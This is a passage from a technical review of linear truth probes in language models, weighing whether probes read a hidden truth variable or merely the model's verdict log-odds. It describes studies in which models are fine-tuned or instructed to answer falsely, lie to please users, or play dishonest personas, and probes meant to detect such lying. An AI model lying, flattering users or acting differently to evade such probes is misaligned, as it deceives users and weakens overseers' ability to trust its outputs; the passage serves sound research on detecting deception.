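$t_P$ may also influence the verdict even if it isn't a preference for any verdict word, because a model can judge "Paris is not in France" by first working out that Paris is in France and then reversing the result. In symbols, it computes $\tau = p \times (\tau p)$. If later layers use $t_P$ in this way, adding $t_P$ to the activations should push the verdict on an affirmative statement towards "True" and the verdict on a negated statement towards "False". Adding $t_G$ should push both towards "True". If $t_P$ only reflects text probability,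 which isn't used to reach the verdict, adding it should have little effect on either.

This affects the comparison between a probe and the gradient of the log-odds, $g_\ell$. On a mix of affirmative and negated statements, the positive and negative effects of $t_P$ would cancel in the average gradient. $t_P$ would then seem irrelevant to the verdict, even though it might be one of the two inputs the model uses to compute it. The gradient therefore has to be averaged separately for each type of statement.

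### Whether the general direction is itself a mixture

The vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$ describe the plane, but so do $\delta_A$ and $\delta_N$. A model might have one feature for correct affirmative statements and another for correct negated ones. Their sum would then look like a general truth direction, even though the model had no single feature for truth. Since each pair of vectors can be computed from the other, fitting the four group averages can't show which pair the model uses. The layer results slightly favour $t_G$ and $t_P$, because one vector growing while the other shrinks is a simpler explanation than two separate features turning towards each other.

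A mixture could also involve properties that never vary in the training data. Suppose all the training statements are in English, and let $\ell$ be +1 for English and −1 for French. If the model has a feature for $\tau\ell$ as well as one for $\tau$, the two are identical throughout training, and the fitted "general" direction is $t_G + t_{\tau\ell}$. On French statements, the contribution of $t_{\tau\ell}$ changes sign. If $t_{\tau\ell}$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe will rank French statements backwards, for the same reason that an affirmative-only probe fails on negations. The same could happen with any property that is constant in the training data, so varying polarity removes only one such confounder.

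This objection can't be answered conclusively, but tests on very different statements make narrow mixtures less plausible. The 52 lying scenarios are one such test. For another, in October 2026, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (*Social Priors*, 2026) fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B using Bürger and colleagues' approach. The training statements were about cities and Spanish-English translations, 354 of each, together with their negations. They then applied the direction, unchanged, to claims about why people use AI.

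For these claims, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on four sets of synthetic documents, each presenting a different motive as the most common among AI users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or just getting a task done. At layer 49, the direction scored the account a copy had learned as more true than the rival accounts, and this held when they negated the claims. The negation check matters because each copy had seen more than 12,000 documents linking AI users with one motive. A direction that tracked association would score both a claim about that motive and its negation highly.

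A direction learned from geography and vocabulary therefore still worked on claims about human motives, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were a mixture of features specific to those two subjects. The four accounts contradict one another, so the direction must have been tracking what each copy had learned to treat as true rather than what is true. The copies also endorsed the same accounts when asked about them. Either a hidden truth variable or a stored tendency to output "True" would produce this result.

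## When the probe and the model's answer disagree

If a probe only reads the log-odds of the model's verdict, it has to go wrong wherever those log-odds go wrong. Suppose the probe's score is $s = f(\Lambda)$, where $f$ is any increasing function. Then for a true statement $A$ and a false statement $B$,

$$s_A > s_B \iff \Lambda_A > \Lambda_B$$

The probe therefore misranks exactly the pairs that the log-odds misrank. A probe that reliably gets those pairs right must be using something else.

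The probe and the model's log-odds should be compared by how they rank statements, since accuracy also depends on a threshold. Suppose a model leans towards "True", so that its log-odds are 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. It answers "True" every time and is right half the time. A trained probe could use the same log-odds with a threshold of 2 and be right every time. It would contradict the model on every false statement while using only the log-odds.

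### Correct answers that the model rarely gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid the threshold problem by ranking candidate answers to the same question. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model, added its greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the likeliest next token), and included the reference answer if it was missing. A second language model labelled each candidate as correct or incorrect. The score for a question is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher:

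$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a correct answer, $\tilde a$ is an incorrect one, and $S$ is the scoring method. Three of the methods use only the model's outputs. Two of these score an answer by the model's probability of generating it, with and without a correction for length. The third, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. Despite its name, it compares the probabilities of the letters "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so it measures the if-asked log-odds under one wording. The fourth method is a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer.

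Gekhman and colleagues, for example, asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
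| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe's perfect result comes entirely from the order of its scores. None of them reaches 0.5, so the probe would reject every candidate at the usual threshold.

The test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average $K$ was 57% higher in Gemma-2-9B and 14% higher in Llama-3-8B. The average gap across the three models was 40%, which implies about 49% for Mistral-7B. These gaps are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14%.

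P(True) was the best output score in every case, so the probe outperformed the model's own judgment of whether an answer was true, as well as its probability of generating that answer. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't tracking the log-odds for that wording of the question, though another wording might have produced better log-odds.

On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, even though the model gave that answer a probability below 0.01 and never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A probe that tracked only text probability couldn't have produced this ranking.

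Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the correct example was the greedy answer, and the incorrect one was sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They wanted the probe to compare answers to the same question instead of learning which questions the model could answer. But a greedy answer is nearly always more probable than such a sample, so text probability would also separate the training pairs. The rare correct answers that the probe ranked first suggest that it learned more than text probability.

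Even so, the probe improved the model's answers only slightly. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable sampled answer raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues don't report the accuracy of picking the answer with the highest P(True).

### Uncertain answers and confident errors

A probe can also disagree with a model because one of them is unsure. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) sorted disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. "Confabulation" means that the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. "Heterogeneity" means that the probe and the model do well on different questions. "Deception" means that the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They stress that this last term doesn't imply an intention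 to mislead.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and factual claims (CREAK). The last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, only where it improved on the probe alone.

| Dataset | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
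|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. The models' answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, a probe that gives about 60% will often disagree with it, even if the probe uses no better information.

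Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. The models' answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing. A strong bias towards one of the two words could explain both the low accuracy and the confident mistakes, as in the example with log-odds of 3 and 1. Liu and colleagues think better prompts for CREAK probably exist. Without a comparison of rankings, the 20-point gap for GPT-J is weak evidence of a hidden truth variable.

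SciQ has no threshold to correct, because both methods choose between the same two answers. But the model's choice depends on the probability it assigns to the words of each answer, so the probe is outperforming text probability rather than an explicit judgment of truth. The weighted average is more informative, because if the probe's preference between two answers were just a rescaled version of the model's, averaging them couldn't change any choices. In GPT-J, averaging raised accuracy to 90.5%, so each contained information the other lacked. This also counts against a simple version of the truth-variable explanation, in which the probe reads a complete record of the truth and the output is a degraded copy of it.

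### Models trained to err when a name appears

When a model makes a natural error, it is unclear whether it had the right answer available. To deal with this, Mallen and Belrose trained models to make errors. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a false rule when "Bob" appeared. For addition, Bob's rule counts a sum as true only if it equals the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so 12 + 34 = 46 is labeled false and 12 + 34 = 56 is labeled true.

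They then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. As on the ally trials in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, Alice's labels fit both the truth and the model's answer. With Bob, the two often differ. To measure the outcome, they calculated how much of the gap between false and truthful behaviour each probe recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

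The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's false labels in his own prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Their average AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.89, so recovering 89% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder version of the test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested only on Bob's hard ones.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
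|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of averages | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The recovery depends on the layer. These figures come from the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at its best layer. In middle layers, logistic regression probes usually still matched the correct answer when the name changed from Alice to Bob. In later layers they were less predictable and sometimes matched the model's false answer.

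The correct answer was still linearly readable in the late layers, however. When Mallen and Belrose trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice. The answer the model was about to give was also linearly readable there, so a late probe that fails on Bob's prompts may have learned to follow that answer instead of the truth.

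The inference dataset is better evidence than the addition dataset. To apply Bob's rule for addition, the model has to work out the true sum, which is most of the computation needed for a correct verdict. In the inference dataset, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "nobody". Logistic regression still recovered 97% of the gap there, although the model didn't need the correct answer to produce Bob's.

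The reverse test makes the result harder to interpret. Probes trained on Bob's labels in his prompts also failed to track the model's output on Alice's prompts. This suggests that the models computed Bob's false answer even when they were about to give the true one, much as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model seemed to compute both. A quantity that persists across names can therefore represent a false answer as well as the true one. Fine-tuning had rewarded the models for both answers, so it may have made them store two where an ordinary model would store one or neither.

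These experiments show that the middle-layer probes weren't reading the answer the model was about to give. The probes could still be reading the answer the model would give if the name were Alice, which is the if-asked version.

### Instructions to answer falsely

A prompt can make a model answer falsely without any fine-tuning. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with a neutral instruction, one to be truthful, and one to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97.33% under the neutral instruction to 10.25% under the deceptive one. Some models complied much less. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 96.03% to 92.16%.

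Long and colleagues trained probes on the activation just before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They labeled each statement with the answer the model had been told to give, so a true statement was labeled "False" under the deceptive instruction. In the Llama model, a probe based on Bürger and colleagues' method reached at most 83.6% accuracy under the truthful instruction, 85.6% under the neutral one and 80.4% under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves its factual signal and that later layers change only which word it outputs.

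The probes don't support this conclusion. Under the deceptive instruction, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, as on the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. Even if the activation contained only the false answer the model is about to give, a probe could predict the requested answer just as well.

Their argument depends on the claim that "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" predicts the requested answer under all three instructions. But they describe training a separate probe for each layer and instruction, so each layer has three boundaries. If one boundary with a fixed sign had worked for all three instructions, that would have favoured the log-odds explanation, because the probe's score would have reversed along with the answer, whereas a factual signal should keep the same sign whatever the instruction.

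Their data could allow a better test, because the Llama model still answered 32.37% of negated statements correctly under the deceptive instruction. With enough correct and incorrect answers, separate probes for the truth and for the model's actual answer would be trained on different labels.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, ran the more direct test on LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads under an instruction to be honest, then applied them under an instruction to lie. They took all the activations from the last token of the prompt, which often ended with a phrase such as "The statement is definitely" so that the next word would be the verdict. With their best prompts, the model answered correctly more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% when told to lie.

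In the early and middle layers, a fair number of the probes transferred well, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%, and the weights of probes trained under the two instructions pointed in opposite directions. A probe that is right 10% of the time picks the false answer about 90% of the time, so these late probes tracked the model's answer, while the early ones tracked something that the instruction to lie hadn't changed.

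Copying activations from honest runs into lying runs also pointed to this part of the network. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 over the last 25 tokens raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Replacing only 46 heads in those layers (0.9% of the model's heads) raised it to 83% on the scientific facts used to select them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate around these layers. The probe results fit that account well, although the best-transferring heads are not a random sample of the model's thousands of heads.

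A frozen probe doesn't always track the truth in ordinary conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer, froze it, and followed its score after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved with the answer that the model kept. A probe that reads the model's verdict would behave this way, but so would one that reads a truth variable that changes along with the answer.

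### What labels add to a probe

A broader objection to any result where a trained probe beats a model's output is that only the probe was fitted to labels. Labels let the probe correct a bad threshold and combine many weak clues, such as how familiar a name is or how hard the question looks, none of which needs to be a truth variable. For example, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that a direction fitted to 50 labelled questions outperformed untrained answer-probability scoring by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

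One way to answer the objection is to give the output the same labels. The simplest baseline fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the log-odds:

$$p = \sigma(\alpha\Lambda + \beta)$$

This corrects the threshold and the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged as long as $\alpha$ is positive. A stronger baseline asks for a verdict in several ways and learns a weight for each:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \Lambda_k + \beta\Big)$$

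Here $\Lambda_k$ is the log-odds under the $k$-th wording. If a probe still ranks new statements better than this baseline, neither the labels nor a badly chosen prompt is enough to explain its advantage.

The baseline has to be limited to a few verdict words, because a baseline that could use the whole vocabulary would be equivalent to a linear probe on the last layer. Any two tokens define an output direction, and a vocabulary contains many more tokens than the final activation has coordinates, so these directions normally span the whole space. Any linear probe on the last layer can then be rewritten as a weighted sum of log probabilities at the same token position. Gekhman and colleagues' formal definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every possible score based on the model's token probabilities, so a last-layer probe could never meet the definition as written. Their experiment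 compared the probe with three such scores, none of them trained.

Liu and colleagues tried a different control by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model's answers scored higher than a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. On SciQ and CREAK, then, labels help outputs at least as much as they help probes. But fine-tuning changes the whole network and could make it use a truth variable that previously didn't affect its answers, so this control can't replace a baseline trained on the original model's outputs.

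Recent studies with stronger baselines find smaller advantages for probes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a combined set of output signals. They still helped on multiple-choice questions, with a gain of 0.0387 for a Llama model, but could add little where the output signals were already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with a baseline that used features of the prompt, such as the category of question. The probe predicted correctness at most 3.0 percentage points better than the baseline, and did 2.5 points worse on one group of questions.

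In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. On standard evaluations, the model's own states gave no advantage. A probe can evidently do well on this task by detecting which questions are hard for models in general. Question difficulty can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they ranked candidate answers to the same question.

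The probes' clearest remaining advantage is on a task designed to remove such clues. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses descriptions of an ant moving around a grid, each with a proposed final position. A classifier that sees only the proposed position can't judge it better than chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the gap between the model's output scores gave 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. But when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes.

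The other way to answer the objection is to train a probe only where the model answers truthfully and test it where the model answers falsely. The probe then can't learn from its labels which false answers to reverse. The main studies differ in which of these controls they include.

| Study | Baseline trained on outputs alone | Probe trained on truthful runs and tested on false ones |
|---|---|---|
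| Gekhman and colleagues | No | Partly: training questions were ones the model answered correctly |
| Liu and colleagues | No, but they fine-tuned one model | No |
| Mallen and Belrose | No | Yes |
| Long and colleagues | No | No |
| Campbell and colleagues | No | Yes |

The transfer results of Mallen and Belrose and of Campbell and colleagues are the best evidence against the objection about labels. But the researchers induced the models' errors, so a probe that read how the model would have answered a neutral question would also have passed. Gekhman and colleagues' models made mistakes without being induced to, and P(True) comes from actually asking a neutral question, but it uses only one wording and involved no training.

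An experiment could combine the two designs by using statements that a model confidently gets wrong under many neutral wordings, a probe trained only on statements that the model gets right, and the baseline that learns a weight for each wording. If the probe still ranked the misjudged statements correctly and the baseline didn't, defenders of the log-odds explanation would have to point to another question that the model would have answered correctly.

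## Whether one truth direction serves all subjects, contexts and tasks

The range of subjects on which a truth direction works is evidence about what it tracks. If a model keeps a single truth variable, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry or fiction, even when it is applied at the full stop and the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict. The current log-odds of "True" against "False" have to be consistent across subjects only once a prompt calls for one of those words. A local feature, such as the association between a city and its country, shouldn't carry over to unrelated subjects with or without such a prompt. Wide transfer can't distinguish a truth variable from the log-odds the model would give if asked, because those should generalise just as well.

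### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests how well probes transfer between five kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Definitional statements are true or false by the meaning of their words, empirical ones concern the world, logical ones depend on inference, and fictional ones concern facts within a story, such as "Peter Pan can fly". For these four kinds, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with a true or false claim. For the fifth kind, ethical statements, the user describes an action and the assistant replies that it is wrong or that it isn't. The probes use activations from layer 33 of 80, averaged over the reply's tokens.

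Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. Local features can't explain this transfer, since knowing that Paris goes with France doesn't help to judge whether a triangle has three sides. The current log-odds also explain the results poorly for the first four sets, where the user never asks whether a claim is true.

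Two clues shared by all four sets could account for part of the transfer. The first is the word "not", which is probably more common in the false statements because a language model wrote them by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". The second is text probability, since true claims are likely to be more probable than false ones, particularly after a request for a fact. The ethical set is a partial check on the "not" clue, because "This is not wrong" is the true reply about an innocent action. True negated statements would be a good test of the probability clue.

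The direction also transfers to fiction. Peter Pan doesn't exist, so the "truth" it responds to must be what is correct within the story, or what people would accept as correct. Bao and colleagues likewise expect probes to capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

### A shared direction or a sum of local ones

The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In one, the model changed its answer to please a user. In the other, an assistant told to play a dishonest person made true claims, which count as lies because the user expects falsehoods. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one.

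*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* correctly concludes that a general truth direction can exist even when transfer fails, because a probe trained on one subject may mix that direction with local features. But the joint probe's success doesn't establish that a general direction does exist. Suppose truth moves the activations for subjects A, B and C by $(1,3,0,0)$, $(1,0,3,0)$ and $(1,0,0,3)$, so that only the first coordinate is shared. A second model has the same shifts, except that the first coordinate is zero. The table gives the score of a true statement when the probe is the sum of the shifts it was trained on. False statements get the negative of each score.

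| Model | Probe trained on | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinate | A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared coordinate | A and B | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| No shared coordinate | A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No shared coordinate | A and B | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The joint probe works on A and B in both models. Only testing on a subject left out of training can show whether there is a shared coordinate, and even then noise may hide a small score. By this test, the five kinds of statement share something, because each probe worked on kinds it was not trained on. The evidence that the lies share it too is much weaker, because the joint probe was trained on both sets of lies.

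The paper also removed directions one at a time by training a probe on all the datasets, projecting its direction out of the activations, and training another probe on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading, and the next four also worked across the datasets. After removing these and other directions shared by several datasets, it still found directions that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the rest.

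In a separate test, it erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth and trained new probes. These were still almost perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on, but they transferred to only some of the other kinds. In the best fit to these results, most of the shared structure was in directions common to three to six of the datasets. A model with one truth variable and no other truth-related features would not behave this way.

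Adding the directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had little effect. The paper measured the log probability of the correct answer to a factual question minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Dataset-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer only 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. We would expect the general direction to help if it were a truth variable that the model uses for many later predictions. However, its training data included sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to those lies lowered the difference even more.

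### Judging statements and judging the model's own answers

Some of the main evidence against a general direction comes from a different task, predicting whether the model's own answer is correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes for this task on seven sets of questions. They report results mainly for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own subjects.

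Azizian and colleagues also tested probes on a subject left out of training. Probes trained on six of the sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. Even the best weighted sum of the six other probes, with the weights fitted to the seventh set's labels, did worse than that probe. One probe trained on all seven sets did nearly as well as the individual probes, but so did a probe made by adding their weights together. This is what the second model in the table predicts.

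Their geometric evidence is less convincing. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. Armstrong and colleagues reported cosines below 0.15 between directions for correct answers on three benchmarks, in two of three small models. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with nearly perfect transfer. Azizian and colleagues also found that probes restricted to a few coordinates used almost entirely different ones for different tasks, but such a probe may pick any of several coordinates that carry the same information.

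A model mostly gives answers that it would also affirm, so a truth variable and the log-odds of "True" would both tend to be high even for its confident errors. A probe trained to detect the model's own mistakes therefore has to rely largely on confidence and the difficulty of the question. The signs of an arithmetic slip may have little in common with the signs of a half-remembered name, so poor transfer between probes trained on different kinds of mistakes is weak evidence about how a model represents the truth of statements it reads.

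Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and applied them to questions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, these probes were generally better at ranking right options above wrong ones than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is good evidence for a truth direction that isn't tied to one subject or sentence form.

They then used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. Filtering may have worked because they sampled 20 answers per question at random, including some to which the model assigned low probability.

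### Stronger models and altered wording

Bao and colleagues argue that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on the negated versions exceeded 0.5. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

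The trend is plausible, but an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success. Each model was also tested at a single layer, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, $t_P$ is still about as strong as $t_G$ at layer 12 for statements about cities. A later layer might have given more successes, so the count partly reflects how early a model applies the "not".

Larger models aren't necessarily more robust to unusual wording. Haller and colleagues altered statements with typos, odd word order or translation, and trained new probes for each kind of alteration. Any fall in accuracy therefore means that truth became harder to read from the activations, not that a probe failed to transfer. As the text became less probable, a nonlinear probe's accuracy fell fastest in Llama 3.1 70B and slowest in the much smaller Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy fell about as fast on questions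 the model normally answered correctly as on the full set.

Negation did not hurt the nonlinear probe's performance in their main test once the probe was retrained on negated statements, which supports the view that earlier failures on negation came from the training data. Translation into French or Spanish hurt performance more than its effect on text probability would predict. Machine translation can introduce errors, but the result suggests that a truth direction learned from English may not work as well in other languages.

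Accuracy fell as the text became more improbable, with a slope of −0.64 for the model's answers when asked directly for a verdict and −0.43 for the linear probe. The comparison favours the probe, because Haller and colleagues retrained it for every alteration while the model had only six examples in its prompt. The probe's shallower slope therefore may not mean that it reads something more robust than the log-odds. The decline in both is what we would expect if typos simply make it harder for the model to recognise what a sentence is about.

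### Counting and multi-step arithmetic

Probes transfer less well to tasks that require several steps, even when the facts are familiar. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements of increasing difficulty that all relied on the same knowledge about cities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on simple city facts also worked on negated statements, pairs of facts joined by "and", and claims that exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country. A model can judge this last kind of claim by checking each city, without counting.

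The probes did worse on longer lists. A probe trained on the two-city claims had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Even probes trained and tested on lists of the same length got worse once the list had three cities, though adding a fourth and fifth made little difference. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two, and probes trained on sums with two had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

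Poulis and colleagues argue that the model must have the information about five-city lists, because a probe trained on them reaches 0.82. But the probe may be using partial clues, and the model may not have finished counting by the full stop, in which case a truth variable couldn't yet record the result. Harder statements are also longer, which could change the activations for reasons unrelated to truth.

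Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low even when the prompt asked for a verdict. The log-odds explanation predicts wide generalisation in that case, but it could still hold if the model often misjudges these lists, because a probe that perfectly tracked the model's log-odds would then score badly against the gold labels. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the model's answers. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's log-odds, instead of with the gold labels, would show whether the probe still follows the verdict.

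### Truth given the context

A probe's output for a statement also depends on the text before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before a hypothesis and measured how the probe's probability changed. One of their datasets uses school science questions. A premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis an answer about when New York has its shortest days. The text labels each premise and answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the probes read the activation at the answer's label.

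A mass-mean probe for Llama-2-7B was trained on questions without premises, then tested with true premises added. It gave an average probability of 0.71 to answers that the premises supported and 0.31 to answers that they contradicted. When the text called the same premises incorrect, these averages moved to 0.54 and 0.46. The gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.08, although the right answers hadn't changed. The probe therefore tracked truth given the context more closely than truth alone.

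Given a premise, a model could accept whatever the text asserts, or ignore the label and rely on its own assessment of the premise. The results for science questions were closer to the first. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned further towards accepting assertions than the base version did.

Irrelevant context also had an effect, though it shouldn't. In the same mass-mean test, random characters in place of the premise shifted the probability 0.68 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it 0.79 times as much. These figures ignore the direction of the shift, so they include random variation. A probe score for one sentence in a long text may still reflect irrelevant material nearby.

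Schouten and colleagues compared the probes with the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", which are its log-odds in another form. These output scores were 80% accurate on the science questions, against 89% for the mass-mean probe and 93% for logistic regression. The output scores were not fitted to labels, so the gap may reflect a poor threshold. Premises affected them in the same way as the probes' scores, with output scores of 0.61 for supported answers and 0.38 for contradicted ones.

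An intervention in Llama-2-13B tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects later statements. Moving an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the probability of answers it supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of answers it contradicted. Copying the added vector forward would have moved both probabilities the same way, so the model must have combined the vector with the relation between the sentences. But the intervention acted at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so it may have worked by making the model treat the label as "incorrect", without involving any separate variable for the premise's truth.

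False examples in a prompt seem to matter less. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples before each MMLU question and found that probes performed almost the same when three of the examples were wrong. False context lowers the probability of correct completions in a similar model. The two results are compatible because AUROC wouldn't change if the false examples lowered every answer's score equally.

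In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth vectors with and without context in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement and took the activation just before its reply. The truth vector for a statement was the activation for the true reply minus the one for the false reply. The vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most alike in the middle layers, but never identical in direction. Context that contradicted the model's stored knowledge changed the direction more than context that agreed with it.

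These measurements say more about verdicts than about truth. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" for a statement, both of its vectors would change sign, and the angle between them would stay the same:

$$\cos(-v_{\text{context}}, -v_{\text{none}}) = \cos(v_{\text{context}}, v_{\text{none}})$$

The angle therefore describes how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of which reply is true. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent relation between these changes and changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False". So context can change how the model represents even a verdict it has been told to give, in ways that the verdict's log-odds don't capture.

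### Expected agreement

A conversation can create an expectation about what the assistant will say, regardless of the facts. The two sets of lies in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* help to separate this expectation from truth. For the first set, the model answered science questions without context, then saw each question again with a biography of an expert who endorsed one answer. The paper counts it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert endorsed the model's original answer, so the assistant agrees with the expert in both cases.

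The labels in the second set are reversed because the assistant is playing a dishonest person. The table shows the AUROC we would expect from a probe for truth and from a probe for agreement with the user's expectations.

| What the probe tracks | Lies to please the user | Claims from a "dishonest" assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5 | Near 1 |
| Observed for probes trained on the five kinds of truth | About 0.55 | About 0.55 |

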